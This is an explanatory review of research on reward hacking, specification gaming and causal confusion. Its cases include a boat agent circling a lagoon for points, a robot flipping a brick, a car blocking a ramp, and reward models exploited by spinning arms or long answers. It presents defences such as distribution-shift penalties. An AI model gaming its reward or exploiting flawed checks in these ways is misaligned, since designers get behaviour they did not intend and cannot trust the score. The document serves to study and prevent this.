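The reward also had a specification fault, which is a fair objection to this diagnosis. The designers presumably wanted the model to solve the problems, not just to name the right letter. A response with bad arithmetic and a lucky A earned full reward, so by that standard S departed from V in training. But the same reward also rewarded lucky guesses when the options were shuffled, and it did little harm there. The fault mattered only because the correct answer was always A in the original training data, so a model could earn full reward every time by answering A.

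The two failures are harder to tell apart when nobody knows how people scored the training data. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful requests. In that case the data were confounded, because "give an informative answer" fitted the judgements as well as the intended rule did. However, OpenAI had told the people who judged the answers to put helpfulness first during training. If they preferred shoplifting advice to a refusal, the score itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the judges had disagreed with each other about such answers, which does not settle which failure occurred.

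### Why some authors call this reward hacking

Mishra and colleagues describe the option-A failure as goal misgeneralization but call it reward hacking in their title, explaining that language model researchers use "reward hacking" for the broader family of failures. Deng and Yang (2024) likewise quote a well-known overview of reward hacking that describes shortcut learning as a closely related concept.

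Some authors merge the terms because they are thinking of learned rewards, like the reward model that favoured long answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) attributes reward hacking mainly to reward models that rely on spurious correlations, and gives "goal misgeneralization" and "shortcut learning" as other names for this behaviour. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reinterprets reward hacking as shortcut learning in the reward model. But the option-A experiment had no reward model, and its reward was computed by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one.

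Dharna and colleagues provide a better case for the name, because they count as reward hacking both exploiting a flawed reward and exploiting a training environment that lets an agent bypass the challenge. Choosing A bypasses the challenge, and they recommend fixing such cases by changing the environment, as shuffling the options does. Like Krakovna and colleagues, they treat the environment as part of the specification, so they accept that the boundary between the two categories is fuzzy.

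Langosco and colleagues offer a simple way to tell the two failures apart: score the bad behaviour with the training reward. Running past a coin earns no reward, and neither does answering A when the answer is D. The Pinball agent's nudging, by contrast, earned a very high score even though it was the wrong behaviour. During training, however, a model that always answers A earns full marks without doing any maths, because the correct answer is always A, so an observer could reasonably think it was gaming the reward.

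## Agents that exploited hand-written rewards

CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, had a flawed reward, whereas CoinRun had a correct reward and flawed levels. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but doesn't directly reward progress around it, though most people take the goal to be finishing fast, ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the points that found an isolated lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting the targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet it averaged 20% more points than human players.

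Circling also earned more than completing the course normally could, so more varied training would not have helped. If the boat had started from random places or raced different opponents, the agent would still have earned the most by heading for the lagoon. Training on courses without a lagoon might have prevented the circling, but only by leaving out the cases that the game scored wrongly. OpenAI instead suggests imitating human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a more sensible reward from many similar games, all of which change what the agent learns to maximize.

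Krakovna and colleagues describe the target points as *reward shaping*, extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. They note that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Potential-based shaping rewards the change in some measure of progress, so going backwards loses as much reward as going forwards gained. A boat rewarded this way for its distance along the course would gain nothing by circling.

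### The robot that flipped a block

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only a finished stack taught the agents nothing, because random movements almost never produce one, so the researchers added smaller rewards for steps such as grasping the brick. In one version, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent earned the reward by flipping the brick over. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and flipping the brick raised that face.

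Unlike the boat's circling, the flip may not have been the highest-scoring behaviour. In the published reward scheme, the agent earns 0.25 for each time step in which the brick is at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for each in which the bricks are stacked. An episode lasts 150 steps, so flipping could earn at most 37.5, while stacking the bricks within the first 50 steps and leaving them there would earn at least 100. If the faulty version used similar values, flipping was only the best behaviour the agent had found.

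More random variation in the training data would probably not have helped, since the arm already started each episode in a random position. A more targeted change to the data might have helped. When Popov and colleagues started episodes at random points along a trained controller's attempts at the task, every agent learned to stack from the reward for success alone. The new starting points made the grasping reward unnecessary but would not have corrected it, because an agent that still earned reward for flipping would have had a reason to flip whenever it couldn't stack.

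### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make behaviour worse. Let J_S(π) be the total score that a policy π earns on average, and J_V(π) its total by the designers' own standard. The score is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_S(π) > J_S(π′) but J_V(π) < J_V(π′).

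If no such pair exists, the score is *unhackable*, and raising it can never make the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable, provided that, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does.

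That proviso matters because allowing random choices makes the score hackable. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first scores 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each situation, weighted by how often the policy reaches it. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, the score and the true reward each have a direction in which they rise fastest. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change of policy raises the score and lowers the true reward. So if the set of policies allows small changes in every direction, an unhackable score must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The result also holds when the set includes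 only policies that are nearly optimal for the score.

Other unhackable scores exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' points must not all lie on one line.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot's score is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though the robot is unlikely to find that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the optimized one and a reference, so the score is hackable only if the optimized policy gives a worse true result than the reference.

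### Proxies that correlate with the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using a similar comparison. The comparison is with a base policy, π₀, which represents the familiar behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy.

They describe the cases a policy meets by its *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. This makes the earlier notation Pπ exact. For a case c, meaning a state and an action,

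Pπ(c) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{cₜ = c}].

Here cₜ is the case at step t, the indicator 1{cₜ = c} is 1 if that case is c and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount factor below 1. P0 is the same measure for the base policy. J_S and J_V are now averages of S and V over these cases instead of totals.

A score is a correlated proxy if r is positive, where

r = E over P0 of [(S(c) − J_S(π₀)) / σ_S × (V(c) − J_V(π₀)) / σ_V],

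and σ_S and σ_V are the standard deviations of S and V under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a score has a lower J_V than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes scores that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

The verdict on an agent depends on the base policy it is compared with. A circling boat is worse than a competent racer but perhaps no worse than a beginner who never finishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* instead compares an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. If the alternative to a flawed insulin controller is no insulin, the controller could be worse than a standard one and still do good. The paper also measures how bad a result is, so a robot that breaks a vase does not count as a catastrophe.

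### How far a policy can safely move

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true result:

(J_V(π) − J_V(π₀)) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(J_S(π) − J_S(π₀)) / σ_S − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's cases differ from the base policy's. It is the average of Pπ(c)/P0(c) over the new policy's cases, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the new policy encounters only cases that the base policy sometimes encounters.

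Suppose a boat's base policy spends 50% of its time racing well, 49% drifting and 1% circling in a lagoon. Racing has a score and a true value of 1, drifting has a score and a true value of 0, and circling has a score of 1.2 but a true value of 0. Under the base policy, the correlation between score and true value is 0.97. The last two columns of the table give changes in units of σ_V.

| Policy | Average score | Average true value | χ² | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
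|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always race | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | at least +0.76 | +1.00 |
| Always circle | 1.20 | 0.00 | 99 | at least −1.01 | −1.00 |

Maximizing the score alone leads to circling, despite the high correlation. One correction based on the theorem is to subtract a penalty of σ_S√(1 − r²) × √χ² from the score. The penalized score is 0.88 for racing, 0.51 for the base policy and 0.02 for circling.

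The penalty can also prevent improvement. If the only better behaviour is something the base policy never does, the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct examples where a better policy exists within familiar cases but the guaranteed change is never positive.

### Traffic, pandemics, insulin and language models

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on several tasks with known flaws in the score:

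- **Traffic:** Autonomous cars among human drivers earned reward for average speed, when the goal was short commutes. One car learned to stop on a motorway ramp and block the cars behind it, which let the motorway traffic speed along.
- **Pandemic:** An agent chose lockdown levels for a simulated population, but its score left out the political cost.
- **Glucose:** An agent gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and its score reflected the cost of the insulin instead of the patients' health.
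- **Language model:** A chatbot trained on scores from a small reward model, while a much larger reward model supplied the "true" reward.

In each task, the score correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, such as a model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). Both penalties use χ², but one compares action probabilities in each state and the other compares occupancy measures.

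| Task | Base policy | Score alone | With action penalty | With occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | not tried |

Optimizing the score alone produced a policy worse than the base policy in every task. The occupancy penalty prevented this and achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose task, but little in the pandemic task. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report each method's results at the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a designer would not have.

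The action penalty fails in the glucose task because small changes accumulate. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the probability of any action, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general. Their proof uses a good state that the agent can leave but never re-enter. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising the chance of leaving from 1% to 2% per step reduces the discounted time spent in the good state by a third.

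For the language model, the two penalties are the same, because each prompt gets one response and that response does not affect the next prompt. That experiment therefore only compares χ² with the usual *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of Pπ(c)/P0(c). KL increases much more slowly for behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. If the base boat spent a millionth of its time circling, a policy that always circled would have a KL of about 14 and a √χ² of about 1,000. The KL penalty gave a slightly lower reward (16.81), and one of its five runs produced a model whose answers beat the base model's only 12% of the time. The researchers did not train on the larger reward model because they found that it could be hacked too.

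### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the uncertainty about the true reward further. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the score under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If z is the policy's improvement in score divided by σ_S, its worst-case improvement is

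r z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²).

This is the exact worst case, so it gives a tighter guarantee than the earlier theorem. For the boat that always races, it guarantees an improvement of 0.89 instead of 0.76.

Nobody can compute the occupancy measures directly in a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues had trained a second network to estimate the ratio Pπ(c)/P0(c). Liu and colleagues also found that this network had too little training, and that some of the resulting policies still reached cases the base policy never met. Training the network longer greatly reduced this problem.

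Their method had better worst-case results and comparable true reward in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and language-model tasks. The method optimizes the worst case, so this is weaker evidence than a clear gain in true reward would be. A version that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did worse when the true reward included features it had not been given. Designers have to choose r without knowing the true reward, and too high a value makes the guarantee unreliable.

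### Whether it matters who broke the correlation

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, gaming a score involves a broken correlation, as the horse classifier's failure did. For example, average speed stopped predicting short commutes when a car learned to block the ramp. The optimizer itself broke the correlation in the boat and traffic cases, but checking for this does not reliably separate specification faults from data faults.

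A change in the environment can expose a flawed score. Suppose a traffic agent has found a harmless way to raise average speed, and the city then opens a ramp where the same driving delays commuters. The score now rewards driving that lengthens commutes, even though the agent's policy hasn't changed.

An optimizer can also break a correlation when the reward is correct, as the tree-chopping agent did by felling its forest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers a broader class of examples, in which an agent plans with a *world model*, a learned prediction of what its actions will lead to. If the predictions are wrong, the agent may choose a plan that works in the model and fails in reality. Searching harder makes this more likely, because the search favours plans that the model overrates. Correcting the reward would achieve nothing, but real experience of the situations that the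 model gets wrong could improve it. (One could call the return predicted by the model the score. The planner would then have a specification fault, but the repair would still be better data for the model.)

The paper proves that whenever a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it in the real environment too. Knowing that optimization led to a worse policy is therefore not enough to tell whether the reward or the model was wrong.

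It is more informative to identify which correlation failed in each case. In CoinRun, the score and the goal agreed on every level, so their correlation r was 1 and nothing the agent did could count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Instead, the coin's position stopped matching the end of the level. In CoastRunners, the score stopped matching the goal, and the agent kept earning points anyway.

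If penalizing an agent for leaving familiar cases prevents a failure, that does not show whether the training data or the objective was at fault. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that researchers use similar penalties in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The reward can be correct in that setting, and the penalty keeps the agent away from situations the recordings don't cover.

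## Driving models and recommenders that changed their own data

The tree-chopping agent broke the correlation it relied on even though its reward was correct. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that a system that only copies correct examples can do the same.

### A car that brakes only when its brake light is on

Imitation learning trains a system on recordings of an expert and scores it on how well it predicts the expert's actions. Suppose a car learns from video that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The car may learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps out.

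Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds out of every thirty. The driver's action changes only twice in those 300 frames, so a model that repeats the action shown by the light is right 298 times, or 99.3% of the time. A model that brakes for pedestrians but gets one frame in a hundred wrong scores slightly worse. But when the light-copying model drives, the light depends on the model's own braking. The light is off when the car sets out, so the model never brakes.

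Every recorded action was correct. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the model should brake, and it gets a lower score if it keeps going. The score matches what the designers want, so this is data confounding, even though the model's own actions made the light useless.

### More information, worse performance

De Haan and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate expert programs that drove a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlled a hopping robot, and played three Atari games. Some of the networks could also see the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted new expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse than the other networks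 even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with two driving models in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the models received the car's recent path as input.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
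| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures are imprecise (6.49 ± 5.72 and 3.38 ± 2.55), but all three driving measures favour the model with less information.

An extra input also harmed the model that predicted arrests, but for a different reason. Arrests were the wrong label, and knowing the neighbourhood helped the model predict them. The driving model's labels are right, but its extra input predicts the right action only while the expert is driving. So a developer who finds that extra information makes a system worse can't tell from this alone which fault caused it.

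### Finding the inputs that matter

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. In the first stage, they train one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the inputs. They hide a random subset at each training step and give the network a list of the inputs that remain. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each gives a different policy.

They then find the best subset of inputs by intervening. In one method, they run the policies, record the total reward each earns, and estimate how much each input helps or hurts. In the other, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. Running the policies identified the right inputs for MountainCar and the hopping robot within tens of attempts, and greatly improved performance in all three Atari games. Asking the expert worked on the first two tasks but not on Atari, perhaps because agreeing with the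 expert is an imperfect proxy for doing well in the game.

The demonstrations alone were not enough to identify which inputs influenced the expert. In MountainCar, each input carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's action, but under 0.03 bits once the previous state and action were known, because the car's current position follows almost entirely from them. A standard statistical test would therefore detect no influence of any input on the expert.

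The method requires inputs that correspond to separate features of the situation. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs, the reward after running the policies fell from −137 to −145, and the reward after asking the expert fell from −140 to −165. They tested the method only on these simple tasks, not on realistic driving.

Withholding a suspicious input by hand is simpler, but the model can then take a similar shortcut using another input. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight controller that copied its last velocity command. Without that command, it relied on the measured velocity instead. Driving researchers have also tried randomly hiding the car's past motion during training, but *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls the problem a persistent challenge.

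### Is this really confounding?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the brake-light failure is ordinary *covariate shift*, in which some situations become more or less common but the right action in each stays the same. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner can see all the relevant variables in these experiments, so

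P(action | do(state)) = P(action | state).

Plain imitation would learn the expert's rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network capable of representing that rule. On this account, the failures come from limited data or unsuitable networks.

To support this, they tested plain imitation on seven standard tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, using stronger optimization and different types of model than earlier experiments had. On MountainCar, the expert scored −99.6, the plain imitator −107.8, and an imitator that also saw the previous action −105.4. The extra input did no harm there and little on most other tasks. But on a walking robot, it lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, with wide variation between runs. Better training can prevent much of the problem, though the results don't show that it always will.

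The two groups are partly talking about different interventions. In the example with 300 frames, the driver brakes in 29 of the 30 frames with the light on, so P(brake | light on) is about 0.97. If someone switched the light on at random moments, the driver would brake only as often as usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 0.10. The light by itself is therefore confounded with braking. But as Spencer and colleagues say, if someone set the whole scene, including the pedestrian, the driver would respond just as in the recordings.

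They also explain why small errors can become serious. Suppose an imitator makes mistakes in 0.1% of the situations the expert encountered, and then acts for 1,000 steps. If these had no lasting effects, it would make about one mistake in total. In the worst case, an early mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. The upper limit on expected mistakes then grows with the square of the number of steps. Here it is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, or a mistake at every step.

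An algorithm called DAgger prevents this by asking the expert to label the situations the learner reaches, but this can take many queries. De Haan and colleagues found that it needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopping robot. Spencer and colleagues instead propose using a simulator to find out which situations the learner reaches, then giving more weight to recordings of similar ones. This works only if the expert sometimes encountered those situations. They proved guarantees for the method but did not demonstrate an improvement, because plain imitation already did well on the standard tasks.

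Both accounts get the same diagnosis under the repair test, because the remedies add or reweight cases and don't require correcting the recorded actions.

### When the confounder is hidden

Spencer and colleagues accept that a confounder hidden from the learner would cause failures even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) studies this harder problem. In its example, an airline's experts set profit margins on tickets. They know about seasonal demand, which the records omit. Changes in operating costs also affect the final prices, but the experts don't know about these changes when they set the margins.

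The recorded action is therefore

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ,

where π_E is the experts' rule, sₜ is the recorded state, uₜ is what only the experts can see, and eₜ is the effect of costs. If eₜ were unrelated to the state, it would average out. But costs persist, so a rise in costs affects both today's price and the earlier prices that shaped today's state. An imitator learns to treat the effect of costs as part of the experts' rule.

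The solution uses an *instrumental variable*, which is related to the learner's inputs but not to the hidden error. If cost changes stop mattering after k steps, the history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, can serve as one. The learner looks for a policy π that satisfies

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

meaning that its errors average to zero whatever the older history was. To do this, the algorithm learns to generate plausible recent histories from the older one, and trains the policy on those.

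In a simulation of the airline, ordinary imitation earned little more than random pricing, while the new method came closest to the experts. Its advantage shrank as k rose from 1 to 20, because older history is less informative about the present. The method also assumes that the hidden error is added to the action, and the user has to know k or an upper limit on it. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach but adds a test for whether a proposed instrument is valid.

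If the goal is to copy the experts' rule, the airline data contain a specification fault. The recorded prices differ systematically from those the rule would give, so the imitator that best predicts them is not the one the designers want. The missing information about seasonal demand is a separate problem, since the experts were right to respond to that demand. The brake-light data had no such specification fault. Shao and colleagues say one could model the pedestrian as a hidden confounder there too, but note that in practice the learner observes the relevant variables.

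### An agent that felled its own forest

The tree-chopping agent also changed the situations it faced, but by becoming more skilled. Shah and colleagues placed it on a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten trees, and it earned 1 point for each tree it chopped. With n trees standing, the chance of a new tree growing was the larger of one in a million and

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11).

This gives a chance of 0.29 with nine trees, 0.17 with three, 0.09 with one and only one in a million with none. An agent that kept nine trees standing could therefore chop about three times as many in the long run as one that kept a single tree.

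The agent trained continuously on 256 copies of the grid at once. When its reward first peaked, it still chopped when only one to three trees remained, and it soon cleared most of the grids. After it learned to let the trees regrow, it chopped mainly when at least seven were standing.

Clearing the forest was not gaming, because the agent lost nearly all its reward by doing it. But chopping the last tree earned a point like any other, so training that counted only the reward from the next few steps would have favoured it. Whether training favours breaking a correlation can therefore depend on how far ahead it counts rewards, even when the reward itself stays the same.

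### Recommenders that can change their users

Counting later results in a recommender's score can create the problem instead of solving it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system scored on how well it predicts which articles users will click. The designers want it to raise its score only by making better predictions, but it can also do so by making its users easier to predict, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes.

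Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *hidden* if the training procedure would not teach that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training. Changing the procedure can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the score.

They built two small "unit tests" to check for this. In one, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both then gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total is lower.

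The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but adds a full point to the next round. The designers set the agent's objective to count only the current round's points, so it passes if it learns to defect. Cooperation is harmless here, but it shows that the agent has learned to give up points now to change its future situation.

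Systems trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then kept the score the same but added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Systems trained this way often failed, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. One reason is that a copy that has invested in later results does better when the procedure compares copies.

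An algorithm can also fail without comparing copies or looking ahead. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. The agent usually repeats its previous move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when the reward is higher. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory.

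### Side effect or gaming

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users visited more often when the recommended articles interested them. Both training methods changed the users, because the researchers had built the simulation that way. But population-based training reached higher accuracy and changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems with equal accuracy above 60%, those from population-based training had changed their users more. The simulation is crude, and the pattern held only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

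The score was misspecified in the same way under both methods, because it gave full credit for accuracy gained by changing users. Under ordinary training, the network learned to predict the clicks it had just seen and changed users as a side effect. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes a similar effect in real algorithms, many of which are designed as if preferences were fixed and so change users unintentionally. Population-based training, by contrast, copied the systems whose users had become easier to predict. This was specification gaming, and it resulted from the choice of training algorithm. Krueger and colleagues conclude that this choice is part of specifying a task.

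*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on a short-video platform that promoted "sleep reminder" content to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign. The campaign revealed strong demand for the promoted content, and the recommender learned from the new data. The platform's staff caused the original change, but the recommender's training reinforced the late-night use they had meant to reduce.

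### Whether training rewarded the break

We therefore need to ask both what broke the correlation and whether training rewarded the system for breaking it. To find out, we can compare a policy that breaks the correlation with a similar one that leaves it intact, using the measure by which training chooses between policies. The car that never brakes would score worse on every frame where the expert would have braked. The recommender that narrows its audience becomes more accurate, but training favors it for this only if the training procedure compares results after the audience has changed.

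Krueger and colleagues tried an experimental version of this comparison, called *context swapping*. They moved each system to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another system benefited from any change it had made. In the unit tests, this removed most of the unwanted behaviour, which is good evidence that training had been rewarding it. Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. The researchers think it is unsuitable there because the copies develop different audiences, which need different recommendations.

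However, rewarding a system for breaking a correlation is not always a fault. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. If drivers heed the warnings, the predicted crashes don't happen, and the system has changed its own data in the way its designers wanted. Such a change counts as gaming only if it raises the system's score without achieving the intended goal.

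## Reward models that learned a correlate of what people wanted

A program can count clicks or measure road speeds, but it can't directly measure whether an answer is helpful or whether a robot fed someone gently. Designers therefore often train a reward model on people's judgements. Any shortcut the reward model learns becomes a flaw in the score used to train the robot or language model.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

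Most people find it easier to choose between two things than to give either of them a number. In *preference learning*, a rater sees two recordings of a robot, or two answers to a question, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. It gives each option a reward, r, and assumes that

P(rater prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

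The reward of a recording is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. If recordings A and B have equal rewards, the rater picks B half the time. If B's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks B 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 raises that to 95%.

The reward model is a neural network trained to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question leaves them unchanged (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*).

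### Robots that failed with an accurate reward model

When a system trained on human preferences behaves badly, it is hard to know whether the reward model or the raters were at fault. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using a known reward function in place of the raters. Their simulated robots had three tasks: moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

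For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it with different amounts of random action mixed in. They paired each recording with every other, so 324 recordings gave 52,326 pairs, and in each pair they labeled the one with the higher true reward as better. They then trained a reward model on these pairs and a new robot on the reward model's scores.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
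|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots trained on the reward model's scores had not simply failed to learn, because in all three tasks the model gave them higher totals than it gave the robots trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4.

In the feeding task, almost all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model should have learned to reward a small distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to reward a small *signed* distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. A simplified version shows why the recordings fit both rules equally well.

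| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −2 | −2 |
| 5 cm in front | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −1 | +1 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, so they predict the same choices there. Behind the head they disagree, and the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth. Ordinary testing barely detects this kind of error. If the spoon went behind the head in 2% of recordings, and the reward model misjudged every pair that included one of those recordings but no others, it would still be right about 96% of the time (0.98²).

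In Reacher, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test recordings. But the arm moved slightly faster in the recordings with high reward, and the model also gave a small reward for speed. The spinning arm moved much faster than any arm in the training data.

### Which inputs caused trouble

Tien and colleagues call an input a *distractor* if the true reward does not depend on it. In Reacher, the distractors included the angles and speeds of the joints. Removing all of them greatly improved the robot's performance, and each one left in made it worse.

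Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the true reward depends on where the spoon is relative to the mouth. The reward model was using a relevant input in the wrong way.

Withholding relevant inputs causes a different problem. In one feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food. When the model could not, the success rate fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, because the true reward still penalized spills.

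Itch scratching required a more complicated rule. The tool had to touch the right place, move far enough from the last point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model had all the necessary inputs but did not learn to combine them, even with correct preferences, more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened.

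Test accuracy was a poor guide to this because training on the learned reward took the robots into unfamiliar situations. In one comparison, the researchers measured how far two reward models were from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger model was closer on the recordings (0.210, compared with 0.233 for the smaller one) but further away in the situations that the trained robots reached (0.707, compared with 0.598).

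### Applying the repair test to the robots

The robot and the reward model need separate tests. Tien and colleagues ran the score half of the test on the robot by replacing the learned reward with the true one, and success in Reacher rose from 10% to 83%. Varying the arm's starting position would probably not have helped, because spinning would still have earned more reward than reaching. The robot therefore failed because of a specification fault, which is why Tien and colleagues distinguish its failure from goal misgeneralization.

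The reward model was scored on how well it predicted the choices, which were all correct because they were generated from the true reward. Neither the scoring nor the choices needed correcting, so any fix had to come from elsewhere. Increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. The extra recordings were of the same kind as the first, so they mostly preserved the misleading correlations.

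The researchers also added recordings of the robot's latest behaviour to the training data 50 times, ten recordings at a time, and used the true reward to rank the new recordings against each other and the old ones. The robots still performed badly. This is evidence that simply adding data doesn't fix the problem, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers kept adjusting a reward model that had already learned the shortcut. Retraining it from scratch on all the recordings would be a fairer test.

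Removing the distractors worked in Reacher, which is the strongest evidence that the data there was confounded. In itch scratching, the main cause was probably that the network had difficulty learning the rule, a problem that neither half of the repair test addresses.

### Why reward models favour long or flattering answers

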